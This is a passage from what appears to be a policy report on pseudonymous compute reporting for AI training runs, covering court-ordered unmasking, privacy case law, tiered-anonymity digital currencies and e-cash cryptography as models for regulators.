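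Requests between countries can also be slow. A US presidential review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests for evidence from the United States took about ten months on average. If Germany took as long to answer a request made on the first day of a 90-day run, the name would arrive about seven months after the run had ended. A treaty would have to set a deadline for answering requests and let a regulator with evidence of serious danger pause the run in the meantime.

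He et al. predict that countries with strong courts will trace people for countries without strong courts only if the request meets their own legal standards. Escrow would then work only among countries that trust one another's courts. Their paper is about AI agents, for which no agreements on recognizing identities exist yet, so nobody can check the prediction.

The United States and the European Union could each appoint a key-holder for their own compute customers and promise to answer each other's court-approved requests. Customers from countries outside the agreement could either report under their own names or use a key-holder inside it. Customers from arms-embargoed countries would probably not get this choice, because US export officials want to know who they are from the start.

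The agreement would also have to cover cloud providers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. They could bypass a German key-holder by demanding the developer's customer file from the provider. Unless the United States agreed to request the names behind training reports only through the key-holder, using a European cloud company with no US business would protect the developer better than any arrangement of keys.

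## Unmasking by warrant

An unmasking starts when a record looks suspicious, and the developer is named only if a judge agrees. Nobody appears to have published an unmasking procedure for AI training, so the one described here combines steps from tax, telecom and search-warrant law. It assumes that the key-holder is an independent public body that acts only on a court order, and that developers must declare any run above 10^26 operations within 30 days of finishing it.

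### One request from start to finish

Alder's run ends on 29 May 2027. On 28 June, the regulator's database shows 1.2 × 10^26 operations under K7Q2-94TM-XB31, and no developer has declared a run with that total and those dates.

The regulator can investigate a good deal before it needs the customer's name. If the chips delivered 30 percent of their rated speed instead of the estimated 40, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, and the customer would have had nothing to declare. The regulator therefore asks the clouds for hardware measurements, and these confirm the 40 percent estimate. It then asks the customer, through Cloud 1, to point to its declaration. The message goes to an engineer who has left Alder, and nobody answers. In mid-July the regulator applies to a judge for a warrant.

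What it has to show depends on the kind of order the law requires. US law offers several models:

| Demand | What officials must show | Does a judge approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | Legal authority, a definite request and reasonable relevance | No, only if someone contests it |
| Order under the Stored Communications Act | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Yes |
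| "John Doe" tax summons | An identifiable person or group, a reasonable basis to suspect a tax violation, and no other ready source | Yes |
| Search warrant | Probable cause and a particular description of what officials will search for | Yes |

The subpoena standard would protect nobody, because it requires only relevance and every report in the database is relevant to the regulator's work. Probable cause is a poor fit if failing to declare a run leads only to a civil fine. The closest model is the John Doe summons, which the tax authority uses when it knows about transactions but not who made them. In 2017, a federal court limited such a summons to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to customers with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, which still covered more than 14,000 people. In Alder's case, the judge would ask whether the total passes 10^26 even on a low estimate,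 whether the regulator has tried to get an answer without the name, and whether the name would settle the matter.

Someone should also argue against unmasking. US courts already let anonymous internet users contest attempts to identify them. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company to try to notify its anonymous critics, and to present evidence for its claims, before it could learn their names. Alder's lawyer could appear for "the customer behind K7Q2-94TM-XB31" and prove the connection by having Alder sign a message with its secret key. Alder would need a law firm that nobody associates with it.

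The judge would normally have Cloud 1 forward notice of the application, this time to the company's legal department. If the customer was a suspected shell company, the judge could delay the notice for a fixed period and appoint a lawyer to argue for it in its absence.

The hardest part of the order to enforce is its scope. The judge may want to release only the name behind the spring run, and the key-holder can open just one encrypted handle, but all of Alder's reports from 2027 to 2029 carry the same tag. If Alder starts training its next model on Cloud 2 on 1 July, any official who knows who filed the spring reports can recognize that run too, along with every later one until the tag changes. Only rules can prevent this: the name could go into a separate case file that the database staff cannot open, and the regulator could be required to get a new order before using the name for any other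 run.

The order could also release less than a name. The key-holder could look up the company behind the handle and say only whether it is on the list of developers who have declared a run. For export control, the key-holder could say only whether the customer's parent company is headquartered in an embargoed country. The judge would release the name only if that answer did not resolve the suspicion.

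### If the suspicion is wrong

Suppose the judge releases the name at once, and officials then learn that Alder had declared its run on 20 June. The regulator's software found no match because the declaration included a final stage of training on Alder's own machines, which raised the total to 1.3 × 10^26 and made the end date later. Alder has done nothing wrong, but several officials now know which reports are Alder's and that it began a new model in July.

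The regulator can tell Alder what happened, seal the case file, and stop anyone from using the name in another investigation, but its staff will still know that the pseudonym was Alder's. A new pseudonym protects only future reports. Alder would need a new secret key, because the tag depends on the key, and its running total would restart from zero. If the July job switched pseudonyms halfway through, the two would be easy to link, because one would stop on the day the other began, on the same chips in the same building. Alder should finish that job under the old pseudonym and use the new one for its next run. Since there are perhaps 20 customers, the registrar should also replace several pseudonyms on the same day so that Alder's new one does not stand out.

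The old reports will still share a tag that officials associate with Alder. The regulator could delete them early, but a developer can continue training from saved weights, so the regulator might then miss a later run that builds on this one. As a compromise, it could keep a sealed copy for 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a run to last.

Because these remedies are weak, the precautions before unmasking matter more. In this example, the yes-or-no check would have cleared Alder without revealing its name to the regulator.

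### Tying the key to a court order

A rule that the key-holder may act only on a court order depends on the key-holder's honesty. Some cryptographers have tried to make breaches of the rule visible, and others have tried to make decryption impossible without an order.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues took the first approach in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). US judges issue many surveillance orders under seal and often forbid the companies that receive them to tell anyone. In this design, a judge who issues a sealed order also publishes a commitment, a number that reveals nothing about the order but prevents anyone from changing it later. The investigators and the company publish commitments to what they request and hand over, and can then prove, without revealing the details, that both match what the judge allowed. The courts can also jointly compute totals, so the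 public learns how many orders there were but nothing about any single case.

For compute reports, the judge, the regulator and the key-holder would each publish commitments in a log. If the log showed two orders and three openings in a year, anyone could see that something was wrong. But a key-holder who opened a report secretly would publish nothing, so the log would look correct. Splitting the key makes secret openings harder but not impossible.

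*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes related proposals. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the parties carry out a warrant through a joint computation that is private but auditable. Bellare and Goldwasser proposed giving a third party only part of a key, so investigators would have to pay for the computing needed to recover the rest. They hoped the cost would discourage mass surveillance. It would be a weak deterrent here, because at $10,000 per name, unmasking all 20 developers would cost only $200,000.

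Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer went further in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), where the warrant itself becomes part of what makes decryption possible. They distinguish two kinds of access:

- **Prospective access** covers only messages that someone encrypts after a warrant becomes active. Earlier messages stay closed, even to someone with the investigators' key.
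- **Retrospective access** also covers messages from before the warrant.

Prospective access needs only fairly standard cryptography. For retrospective access, the paper uses a ciphertext that only someone who can prove that a valid warrant appears on a public log can open. This requires a form of witness encryption, in which the proof of a statement serves as the key. No practical version is known, and the paper also shows that retrospective access is hard to achieve without some such tool.

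This is a problem for compute reports because the regulator usually wants the name behind a run that has already happened. Prospective access would suit a narrower order, such as one that identifies the customer only if it starts another large run. For past reports, the practical substitute is to give a court a share of the key and require that share for every opening, or to use the message-dependent opening described earlier, where the court releases a key for one report. Both work with existing methods, but they require the court to keep a secret safe for years.

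### The provider already knows

The precautions so far protect only the escrow. An official with subpoena power can still ask Cloud 1 which customer its report describes, and get Alder's name without involving a judge or key-holder.

US law makes it easy for agencies to identify a subscriber without a warrant. Under the Stored Communications Act, agencies with subpoena power can demand a subscriber's name, address and source of payment from companies that offer storage or processing to the public, without having to tell the subscriber. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also subpoena business records in export cases. The recipient of a subpoena hands over the records itself and can go to court first, whereas officers with a warrant can search at once. This difference is the usual justification for requiring less of officials who use subpoenas.

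The Constitution gives Alder little protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of their transactions, because they gave the information to the bank voluntarily and took the risk that the bank would pass it on. Under this rule, the third-party doctrine, the government does not conduct a "search" when it gets such records, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not apply.

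*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for a week or more of location records from a mobile phone company. The Court reasoned that such records reveal far more than bank records do, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because they need their phones. Neither reason applies well to Alder. Its invoices reveal a business plan, which is valuable but not intimate, and it chose its cloud providers and signed contracts with them. Companies also have weaker Fourth Amendment privacy rights than people do.

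*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) protects the business that holds the records, not the customers named in them. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck this down because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment, but it accepted that an administrative subpoena would be enough. Cloud 1 could therefore contest a demand for Alder's name, but it could also choose to comply to keep good relations with the regulator.

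*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies this body of law to cloud computing. Lu concludes that usage records, such as how much compute a customer bought, probably fall outside the Fourth Amendment, and that names and payment details also count as transactional data. Encrypted training data and models probably remain protected, because customers who encrypt their data and keep the keys have tried to keep everyone out, including the cloud provider.

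The note also discusses when a provider that inspects its customers' work becomes an agent of the government, subject to the Fourth Amendment. Courts have held that companies do not become agents merely because they must report child abuse images they find. Lu thinks the same would hold for the 2024 cloud proposal, which required providers to report what they knew but did not require them to search. A law that made providers examine training data would probably make them agents. Pseudonymous reporting falls in between, since providers would have to measure and classify every large job. If they used only their own usage records, Alder would still have trouble showing that they had invaded its privacy.

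Lu sees a separate limit in the First Amendment, which restricts laws that compel speech. The government may require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. A requirement to judge whether a model could be used maliciously would be harder to defend. The form described earlier mainly collects plain facts.

### Geofence warrants

Police have already used a procedure much like pseudonymous reporting. They used geofence warrants to ask Google which phones had been near a crime scene. Google and officials worked out a protocol in which Google first gave them records without names and identified users only at the end. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

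The leading case began with a robbery of $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The warrant drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the building, and the search went like this:

| Step | What Google released | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere over two hours, without names | 9 |
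| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. An appeals panel ruled that no search had occurred, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared the two hours of data with Google. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on that question. In another robbery case, the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Constitution forbids, but it also upheld the use of the evidence.

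On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that the police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location records. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, said that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phones' location records, even when the records cover only two hours and even when a company stores them. The government had argued that users chose to turn on the location service, but Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice.

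The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported on 20 October that the appeals court had scheduled a hearing, and no ruling appears to have followed. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the appeals court to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) had supported the government and argued that the first step was lawful, but found the second step's legality unclear.

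The details of the search matter more for Alder than the ruling. The police chose which users to follow from one step to the next, and the warrant contained no criteria for that choice, only a promise to "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that officers first asked for further data and account information on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users in the second step had traveled to or from homes, a school or a hospital. Jackson would have held that the second and third steps violated the Constitution because officers never had to justify them to a magistrate.

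An AI regulator would start at the equivalent of Google's first step, with nameless records of every large customer. The law should therefore require a judge's approval for each further step, including a request for Cloud 1's daily logs. It should also make the selection criteria public. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) proposes the same general principle, that officials may keep the details of an investigation secret but must follow a procedure that citizens can read and challenge.

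The Fourth Amendment also applied to the early steps, even though the records had no names. Kerr had advised the Court not to rely on the anonymity of those records, and the majority did not treat it as an exemption. So if a regulator demanded information in which Alder does have a constitutional privacy interest, such as its training data, a pseudonym would not remove the need for a warrant.

*Chatrie* probably does not extend to Alder's invoices. The majority distinguished location records from bank records, as *Carpenter* had, and did not overrule *Miller*. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked whether the Court meant to give the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial". He would decide such cases by whether the data belong to the customer. Under that test, Alder would have a stronger claim to its model and data than to Cloud 1's billing records. Justice Alito warned in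 dissent that the decision would unsettle the law well beyond geofences. Lower courts may prove him right, but for now a company needs a statute to protect its name.

### The position in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice usually requires a court or an independent body to give approval before anyone can access records that reveal details of a person's private life. It ruled in *Prokuratuur* (2021) that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to give that approval.

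Names alone get less protection. In April 2024, the court let a French anti-piracy agency match internet addresses to names without prior approval, as long as internet companies kept the different kinds of data strictly apart. The court required independent review once repeated matches could reveal more about a person's private life. A European compute scheme could likewise require light review to unmask a single name and review by a judge to reveal a customer's whole training history.

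The provider problem exists in Europe too. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has been able to order a cloud provider in another to identify a subscriber, normally within ten days. This power covers only criminal cases, so an AI regulator would need its own. EU data-protection law protects people, so it covers Alder's owners and engineers but not the company's name as such.

### Making the escrow bind

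The escrow limits the government only if the law also bars it from getting the identity from the provider, or requires the same judge to approve that request. The United States has done both for other kinds of records.

The Census Bureau must keep companies' answers confidential. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), however, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies that a paper company had kept in its own files. Congress responded the next year by making those copies immune from legal process. Alder needs a similar but broader rule. Protecting Cloud 1's copy of the report would achieve nothing, because the invoice also shows who is behind the report. The law would have to bar officials from using any provider's records to find out who is behind a training report, and from using a name they obtained that way.

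Such a ban needs exceptions. Tax inspectors who are already investigating Alder by name, for example, should still be able to ask Cloud 1 for its invoices. But an official could then request the invoices of all 20 developers, supposedly for other reasons, and look for 8,128 chips in Iowa. The law would also have to forbid agencies from matching invoices with training reports, and an inspector would have to check the database's search logs.

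Congress took a milder approach to bank records. After *Miller*, it passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers and give them time to object before a bank hands over their records. The act protects only individuals and small partnerships, so it would not cover Alder, but a similar law for cloud customers could. Such a law could require the same court order whether officials ask Cloud 1 or the key-holder. Officials would then gain nothing by avoiding the escrow, and Congress would not have to define which uses of an invoice are forbidden. For a national scheme, a law like this is probably the better choice.

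A design change could also close the route. In July 2025, Google moved its users' location records from its own servers to their phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Cloud 1 could similarly avoid learning Alder's name. Alder would show its credential, pay through an agent and appear in Cloud 1's files only as a pseudonym. But Cloud 1 would then be extending tens of millions of dollars of service to a company it could not identify or sue. It could not check the credential against a contract, notice a straw customer, or carry out the ownership checks that export rules require. This arrangement might work for a $1 million job paid in advance, but it would hardly work for a frontier training run.

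If neither the law nor the design changes, a more modest scheme is still possible. The regulator can add up runs across cloud providers, and a thief who copies its database gets no names. Officials must write to a provider each time they want a name, which leaves a record outside the agency and lets the provider object. The scheme needs no escrow key, and it works roughly as the Consolidated Audit Trail has since the SEC removed investors' names from it.

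An escrow key would then mainly help the government, by giving officials a second way to find a customer whose provider had closed, lost its records or moved beyond the reach of a US subpoena. That may be reason enough to add one, but the government should not then present it as protection for customers.

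## Digital currencies with tiered anonymity as a model

A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is electronic money that a central bank issues, as it issues banknotes. People spend it with an app or a card, and their balance is a claim on the central bank instead of on a commercial bank.

Designers of digital currencies have the same problem as a regulator of AI training. They want small payments to be nearly as private as cash, but money-laundering rules require checks on large ones, and people can avoid the checks by splitting a large payment into small ones. Several central banks have tried tiers, with fewer checks below a limit. A compute law could likewise require no report for small uses, pseudonymous reports for larger ones and named reports for the largest.

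### Who can still see the payer

In 2019, the European Central Bank (ECB) and its partner central banks tested "anonymity vouchers" in a prototype. CoinDesk's *'Anonymity Vouchers' Could Bring Limited Privacy to CBDCs* (2019) explains that every user would regularly receive the same number of vouchers, whatever their balance. Each voucher let the user send one unit of currency without a check by a dedicated anti-money-laundering authority. The vouchers expired, and users could not give them to anyone else.

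Ledger Insights gives €150 a day as an example limit. Someone who split €1,000 into ten payments of €100 would run out of vouchers on the second payment. The ECB wanted a cap to prevent this kind of splitting, according to its later summary, *The Eurosystem's analysis of privacy-enhancing techniques in central bank digital currencies*. The system could enforce the cap without recording how much anyone had spent.

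The payer's bank still knew who had made a small payment, but not whom they had paid. The prototype hid names from the central bank, but Modern Consensus' *Rationing Privacy* quotes the ECB's paper as saying that the central bank "still receives all information carried by redeemed units", which included the units' past transactions.

China's digital currency, the e-CNY, offers what the central bank calls managed anonymity. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (Nijsse and Pinto, 2026) puts the limit for this anonymity at 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) per transaction. The central bank says an internal firewall protects users' data, but it has not published how the system works, so outsiders cannot verify who has access to identities. The central bank can also reverse payments and deactivate wallets.

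The Sand Dollar of the Bahamas has two tiers for consumers, which Wenker (2022), in *Retail Central Bank Digital Currencies, Disintermediation and Financial Privacy*, sets out:

| Wallet | Most a user can hold | Most a user can spend in a month | Official ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | $500 | $1,500 | Not required |
| Tier II | $8,000 | $10,000 | Required |

A Tier I user still has to give some identification, such as a phone number. Anyone who can look up the number's owner can identify the user, and Nijsse and Pinto found no privacy technology that would prevent this. Nigeria's eNaira also reduces the identity check for its lowest tier, but it links wallets to bank accounts, so the bank knows who owns the wallet.

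The digital euro has moved away from vouchers. Moneyness' *The ECB's digital euro* (2020) notes that an ECB report that year said anonymity might have to be "ruled out". In the design that the ECB published in October 2025, payments settle under pseudonyms that the user's bank or payment company can link to a person but the central banks cannot. Offline payments, made from a secure chip in a phone, would be about as private as cash, although the ECB has not published the cryptography. It plans a pilot for 2027 and could issue the currency in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law.

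### Why a weaker identity check is not enough

*The Development of Central Bank Digital Currency in China* (Goodell and Al Nakib, 2021) points out that a wallet links all of its owner's payments to one another, so people don't necessarily have privacy just because they can open one without giving a name.

A nameless wallet can protect a careful criminal better than an ordinary shopper. Suppose a shopper puts €150 in one and spends €40 at a pharmacy. They will probably spend the other €110 elsewhere, and the same record will show every purchase. If one of these is a home delivery, whoever has the record can attach a name to all of them. A criminal can avoid this by emptying the wallet in a single payment and opening another.

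*Response to "The digital pound"* (Goodell, 2023) traces the problem to balances. A system that keeps a balance has to link each payment to the previous one, whereas separate digital coins need no visible link to each other. Goodell and Al Nakib would let people withdraw such coins into wallets they control themselves. The customer's bank would identify the customer at withdrawal, and the payee's bank would identify the payee at deposit, but neither bank could tell which withdrawal had funded which purchase.

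Pseudonymous compute reports are deliberately linkable, despite the weakness this creates, because the regulator has to link Alder's reports to add up the compute in them. A spending limit on unlinkable coins would remove the need for these links, if it could be enforced.

### A monthly limit on payments nobody can see

A limit on each payment is fairly easy to enforce. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes an extension of the private currency Zerocash in which any payment above a limit is invalid unless an authority signs it. But people can get around this limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

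Tomescu, Bhat and colleagues (2022), in *UTT*, limit the total a person can send anonymously in a month. A patent application on the system, *Accountable Decentralized Anonymous Payments* (2024), explains how:

1. A registration authority verifies the user's identity and signs a credential, which ties the user's public identifier to a secret key.
2. Each month, the user shows this credential to an auditor and receives a "budget coin" worth the monthly limit. It cannot buy anything, and it expires.
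3. To pay someone, the user gives the bank ordinary coins and the budget coin, disguised so that the bank cannot recognize them. The bank issues new coins for the payee, the user's change and the remaining budget. It does not learn the names or the amounts.

The auditor therefore knows who has received a budget but not what they do with it.

The bank has to check the arithmetic without seeing the numbers. For this, the user hides each amount in a commitment, which in the small number system used for Alder could be 3^amount × 2^r, with r chosen at random. Multiplying two commitments adds the amounts inside them. Suppose a user with a budget of 3 pays someone 2:

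| | Amount | r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Payment | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Budget after | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The bank sees only the commitments. It multiplies 3 by 12 to get 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. This matches the commitment to the old budget, so the payment and the new budget add up to the old one. The user has to choose the values of r so that they add up too.

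This check alone would let the user cheat, because the powers repeat after 11 steps. A user who paid 4 from a budget of 3 would have −1 left, which counts as 10. Since 4 + 10 is 14, which counts as 3, the bank's check would pass and the user would have a larger budget than before. The user therefore has to add a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between zero and a maximum without revealing the number. If the maximum is 4, no valid proof exists for 10. Another proof shows that the change and the remaining budget go back to the same user, and a one-time code prevents anyone from spending a coin twice.

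A user who has used up the budget can still pay with the auditor's approval. The auditor might ask for all the details of the payment or only for proof that the money is going to a charity, but earlier payments stay private.

Tomescu and colleagues split the authorities' keys among several servers. With seven servers, any three can issue coins, but fewer than three can neither issue coins nor read payments. Three could also derive a user's decryption key and use it to find the payments that user had made, because each payment returns encrypted change. A compute regulator would instead need to find the name behind a given report. In *PEReDi* (2022), a CBDC design that also enforces limits, a committee can decrypt records stored with the payments to find out who took part, or trace one person's payments, but payer and payee must both be online for each transaction.

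UTT handled almost 1,000 payments a second in tests, and more than 10,000 when the researchers divided the work among 60 groups of servers. On his website, alinush, Tomescu mentions a pilot test with Israel's central bank. He also states the assumption that nobody can register twice, on which the limit depends.

### Brazil's Drex pilot

Brazil's central bank tested several privacy tools in the first pilot of Drex, its digital currency platform. One, Anonymous Zether, successfully hid the sender and receiver among a group of participants, but the central bank reported that it "did not guarantee full disclosure to regulators and other authorities". Another, Rayls, gives each participant a ledger that only its owner can see. It preserved anonymity, but with it the platform processed fewer than 10 transactions a second, compared with 150 without a privacy layer. In the second phase, the central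 bank shifted its focus from privacy to programmability and business models.

Speed would not be a problem for compute reports. If a few hundred customers generated 1,000 reports a year, a system that handled 10 a second could process them all in under two minutes. The disclosure problem is more relevant. Zether worked as its designers intended, but they had not designed it to give the authorities the access that Brazilian law required. The encrypted handle in Alder's reports does give the authorities a way to get access, but a government should still test an unmasking from start to finish before requiring providers to file reports.

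Nijsse and Pinto compared 20 central bank digital currency projects and found that privacy features common in early proposals had mostly disappeared by launch. They blame regulators' demands, slow or immature technology, and two institutional causes. First, no one can be held responsible for monitoring payments that no one can read. Second, banks and regulators suffer directly when oversight fails, while the harm from weak privacy is spread across citizens who have no part in the design.

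Responsibility is easier to assign for compute, because Cloud 1 knows what Alder rents and can be fined for a false report. Alder and its competitors are few, rich and easy to organize, so they could defend their privacy better than shoppers can, but they might also use their influence to weaken the reporting duty itself. The pressure that Nijsse and Pinto describe would more likely fall on the smaller companies in the middle tier, which have less money for lobbying.

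### Three tiers for compute

No one appears to have published a tiered scheme for compute, so the scheme here combines the currency designs with the reports described earlier. The costs are based on the same prices and chip speeds as Alder's run.

| Tier | Compute | Approximate cost | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Up to 10^24 operations a year for a corporate group, across all clouds | Up to $1 million | Nothing |
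| Pseudonymous report | More than this, but no single run above 10^26 | From $1 million | Pseudonym, operations and dates |
| Named report | A run above 10^26, added up across clouds | More than $99 million | The same, with the customer's name |

The middle tier resembles a proposal for stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency. *Comment in Response to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Advanced Notice* (Duffie, Olowookere and Veneris, 2025) suggests that software could screen encrypted payments and automatically report suspicious ones. The authorities would first see the transaction without the name. They would have to present enough evidence to get the name from whoever issued the user's credential. The paper leaves open what courts should require, and acknowledges that current software can apply only simple criteria, such as an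 amount above a threshold.

Most developers lose little by being named in the top tier, since they already have to declare runs of this size. Naming would matter mainly for failed runs and internal models that they would not otherwise have to declare. The regulator would then rarely need a warrant for a large run. It would use the escrow key mainly to identify suspicious customers in the middle tier and those who pass 10^26 without giving their names.

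#### A yearly allowance

Vouchers like the ECB's could enforce the lowest tier's limit. Each corporate group could receive 100 vouchers a year, each good for 10^22 operations, or about $10,000 of compute. A cloud provider would collect vouchers as the customer used its machines and start filing reports when they ran out. As in the ECB's prototype, vouchers would expire and nobody could transfer them.

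A company that rents a few chips should not have to register for vouchers, so each cloud provider could exempt the first 10^22 operations a customer uses in a year. With ten providers, a customer could exempt at most 10^23 operations a year, a thousandth of the legal threshold.

If the registrar kept a list of each customer's remaining vouchers, it would see which clouds each customer used and how much. UTT's budget coin could prevent this. The registrar would issue a coin worth 100 vouchers, and the customer would prove to each cloud that it had enough vouchers left. Cloud 1 would know how many vouchers it had collected from Alder but not how many Alder had used elsewhere. The clouds would need a shared list of used coins, which would contain no names.

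The vouchers would stop customers from getting a separate exemption at every provider. At an exemption threshold of 10^24, however, fewer than ten exemptions add up to less than a tenth of the legal threshold, so the vouchers are hardly worth the trouble.

Shared allowances become more useful if the regulator wants fewer reports. Raising each cloud's threshold to 10^25 operations would spare companies that spend less than about $10 million, but a customer could then hide almost 9 × 10^25 operations by using nine clouds. A shared allowance of 10^25 would spare most of the same companies and let each group hide no more than 10^25 operations in a year. A run that crossed New Year could use two allowances, so the regulator would have to start asking questions at about 8 × 10^25.

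#### Alder's path through the tiers

Alder's three clouds together perform about 1.33 × 10^24 operations a day. With an allowance of 10^24, Alder runs out of vouchers after 18 hours. The clouds then start reporting its use under its pseudonym. The regulator can add 10^24 to the total they report, because customers appear in the database only after using all their vouchers.

The total passes 10^26 at the end of 14 May 2027, the 75th day of the run. Alder must then let its clouds add its name to the reports, though it could do so as early as 1 March because it knows how large a run it has planned. This timing assumes the clouds send updates during the run, since a single report at the end would move Alder into the top tier only after it had finished training.

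In UTT, a user who exceeds the budget reveals only the new payment. Alder reveals more, because anyone who learns its name can also link it to every earlier report with the same tag, including those on smaller projects that never came near 10^26.

### How far compute resembles money

Tiered currencies are meant for millions of people, who can hide among one another. Even the Sand Dollar, used in a country of roughly 400,000 people, had about 28,000 wallets in early 2022. The 20 or so companies that could afford Alder's run are too few to hide this way. A pseudonym can hide a customer as a small anonymous payment does only in the middle tier, which has more customers.

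People are also harder to duplicate than companies. A central bank can issue one monthly budget per passport, but Alder could hide its whole run under allowances of 10^24 if it set up 120 companies that the registrar believed to be unrelated. Creating them would be cheap. Alder would find it harder to explain why 120 new companies had each spent $1 million on compute in the same three months, but without reports the regulator might not notice the spending. The clouds would therefore have to watch for groups of customers whose machines exchanged data.

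Payments and training runs also involve different secrets. Goodell defends private payments as a human right, because people have to buy things to live and their purchases reveal their habits, health and relationships. Alder has no comparable claim. Duffie and colleagues explain that companies want to keep amounts, times, payment patterns and business partners confidential, since competitors could exploit them. A tiered wallet mainly hides the name, but every report in the middle tier still contains the size and dates of the run. UTT hides amounts as well as names, but a regulator needs to know the size of a run to regulate it.

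Compute is also simpler to monitor than money, because a chip-hour is gone once used and doesn't circulate. The ECB had to worry that a later holder's bank could see where a unit of currency had been, but no one receives Alder's used chip-hours. Every sale of compute also involves a provider that knows the customer, whereas two people can exchange cash without a third party. However, compute is harder to measure, because a cloud has to estimate operations, while a payment has an exact amount. The vouchers should therefore count chip-hours adjusted for chip type, which the cloud can read from its invoices.

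Trained models, however, can circulate. A company can use its allowance to train a model, then sell the weights to another company, which continues training with its own allowance. After 100 such steps, the model would have received 10^26 operations of training that no cloud had reported. The rule against transferring vouchers would not prevent this, because the companies would be transferring only weights. The process would be slow and would need many willing partners, but a legal limit on unreported compute would still have to count the training already in any weights a company buys.

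The weakest part of the analogy is the assumption that small amounts are harmless. It is reasonable for most purchases: a limit of $1,500 a month makes large-scale money laundering difficult, even if someone can still buy something illegal. The danger of an AI model depends less directly on the compute that one customer uses. Someone can download a capable model and retrain it for a harmful purpose at a tiny fraction of the original cost. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Retraining a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take:

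6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

That is about 21 chip-hours on H100s, or $60 at the prices used here, and less than a hundredth of one voucher. A limit low enough to catch this job would also cover a vast number of ordinary customers, and the regulator still couldn't tell from the report what the training was for. Tiers based on compute can help a regulator find developers who build very large models from scratch, but preventing the misuse of existing models would require other rules, such as controls on releasing dangerous weights.

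## Automatic triggers for unmasking

A law can state in advance when a customer loses its pseudonym, instead of leaving each case to a judge. For example, it could require unmasking when a pseudonym's total has passed 10^26 operations and no developer has declared a matching run within 30 days of the run's end. Alder would meet this condition on 28 June 2027 if it didn't declare its run.

When a permissive trigger fires, the key-holder may open Alder's reports or decline to. A mandatory trigger requires the key-holder to open them, even if everyone involved suspects a clerical mistake. A self-revealing trigger needs no key-holder, because anyone with enough of Alder's reports can calculate Alder's real name from the numbers in them.

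Nobody appears to have published any trigger for compute reports. Self-revealing identities come from electronic cash, where cryptographers have studied them since the 1980s.

### Coins that identify a double spender

An electronic coin is a number signed by a bank, so anyone could copy it and try to spend it twice. The bank could prevent this by approving every payment as it happens, but Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990) considered that expensive. Their paper, *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, describes a coin that a shop can accept without contacting the bank. Customers stay anonymous if they spend each coin once, but spending a coin twice gives the bank enough information to identify the customer's account.

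Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya (2006), in *Compact E-Cash*, explain a simple version. The coin contains the customer's identity number, I, and a random secret, s, neither of which the shop can see. The shop picks a random number, R, and the customer has to answer with

T = I + R × s mod p

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder on division by a prime p. The customer also proves that the answer fits the coin.

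Let p be 101, I be 42 and s be 17. The first shop picks R = 3 and receives 42 + 51 = 93. This reveals nothing about the customer, because every possible identity fits some secret. An identity of 60 with a secret of 11, for example, also gives 93. If the customer spends the coin again at a shop that picks R = 8, the answer is 42 + 136 = 178, which leaves 77. The bank now has two equations with two unknowns:

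I = (T1 × R2 − T2 × R1) ÷ (R2 − R1) = (93 × 8 − 77 × 3) ÷ (8 − 3) = 513 ÷ 5

513 leaves a remainder of 8. Dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 81 here, because 5 × 81 leaves 1. Multiplying 8 × 81 gives 648, which leaves 42, so the answer is 42.

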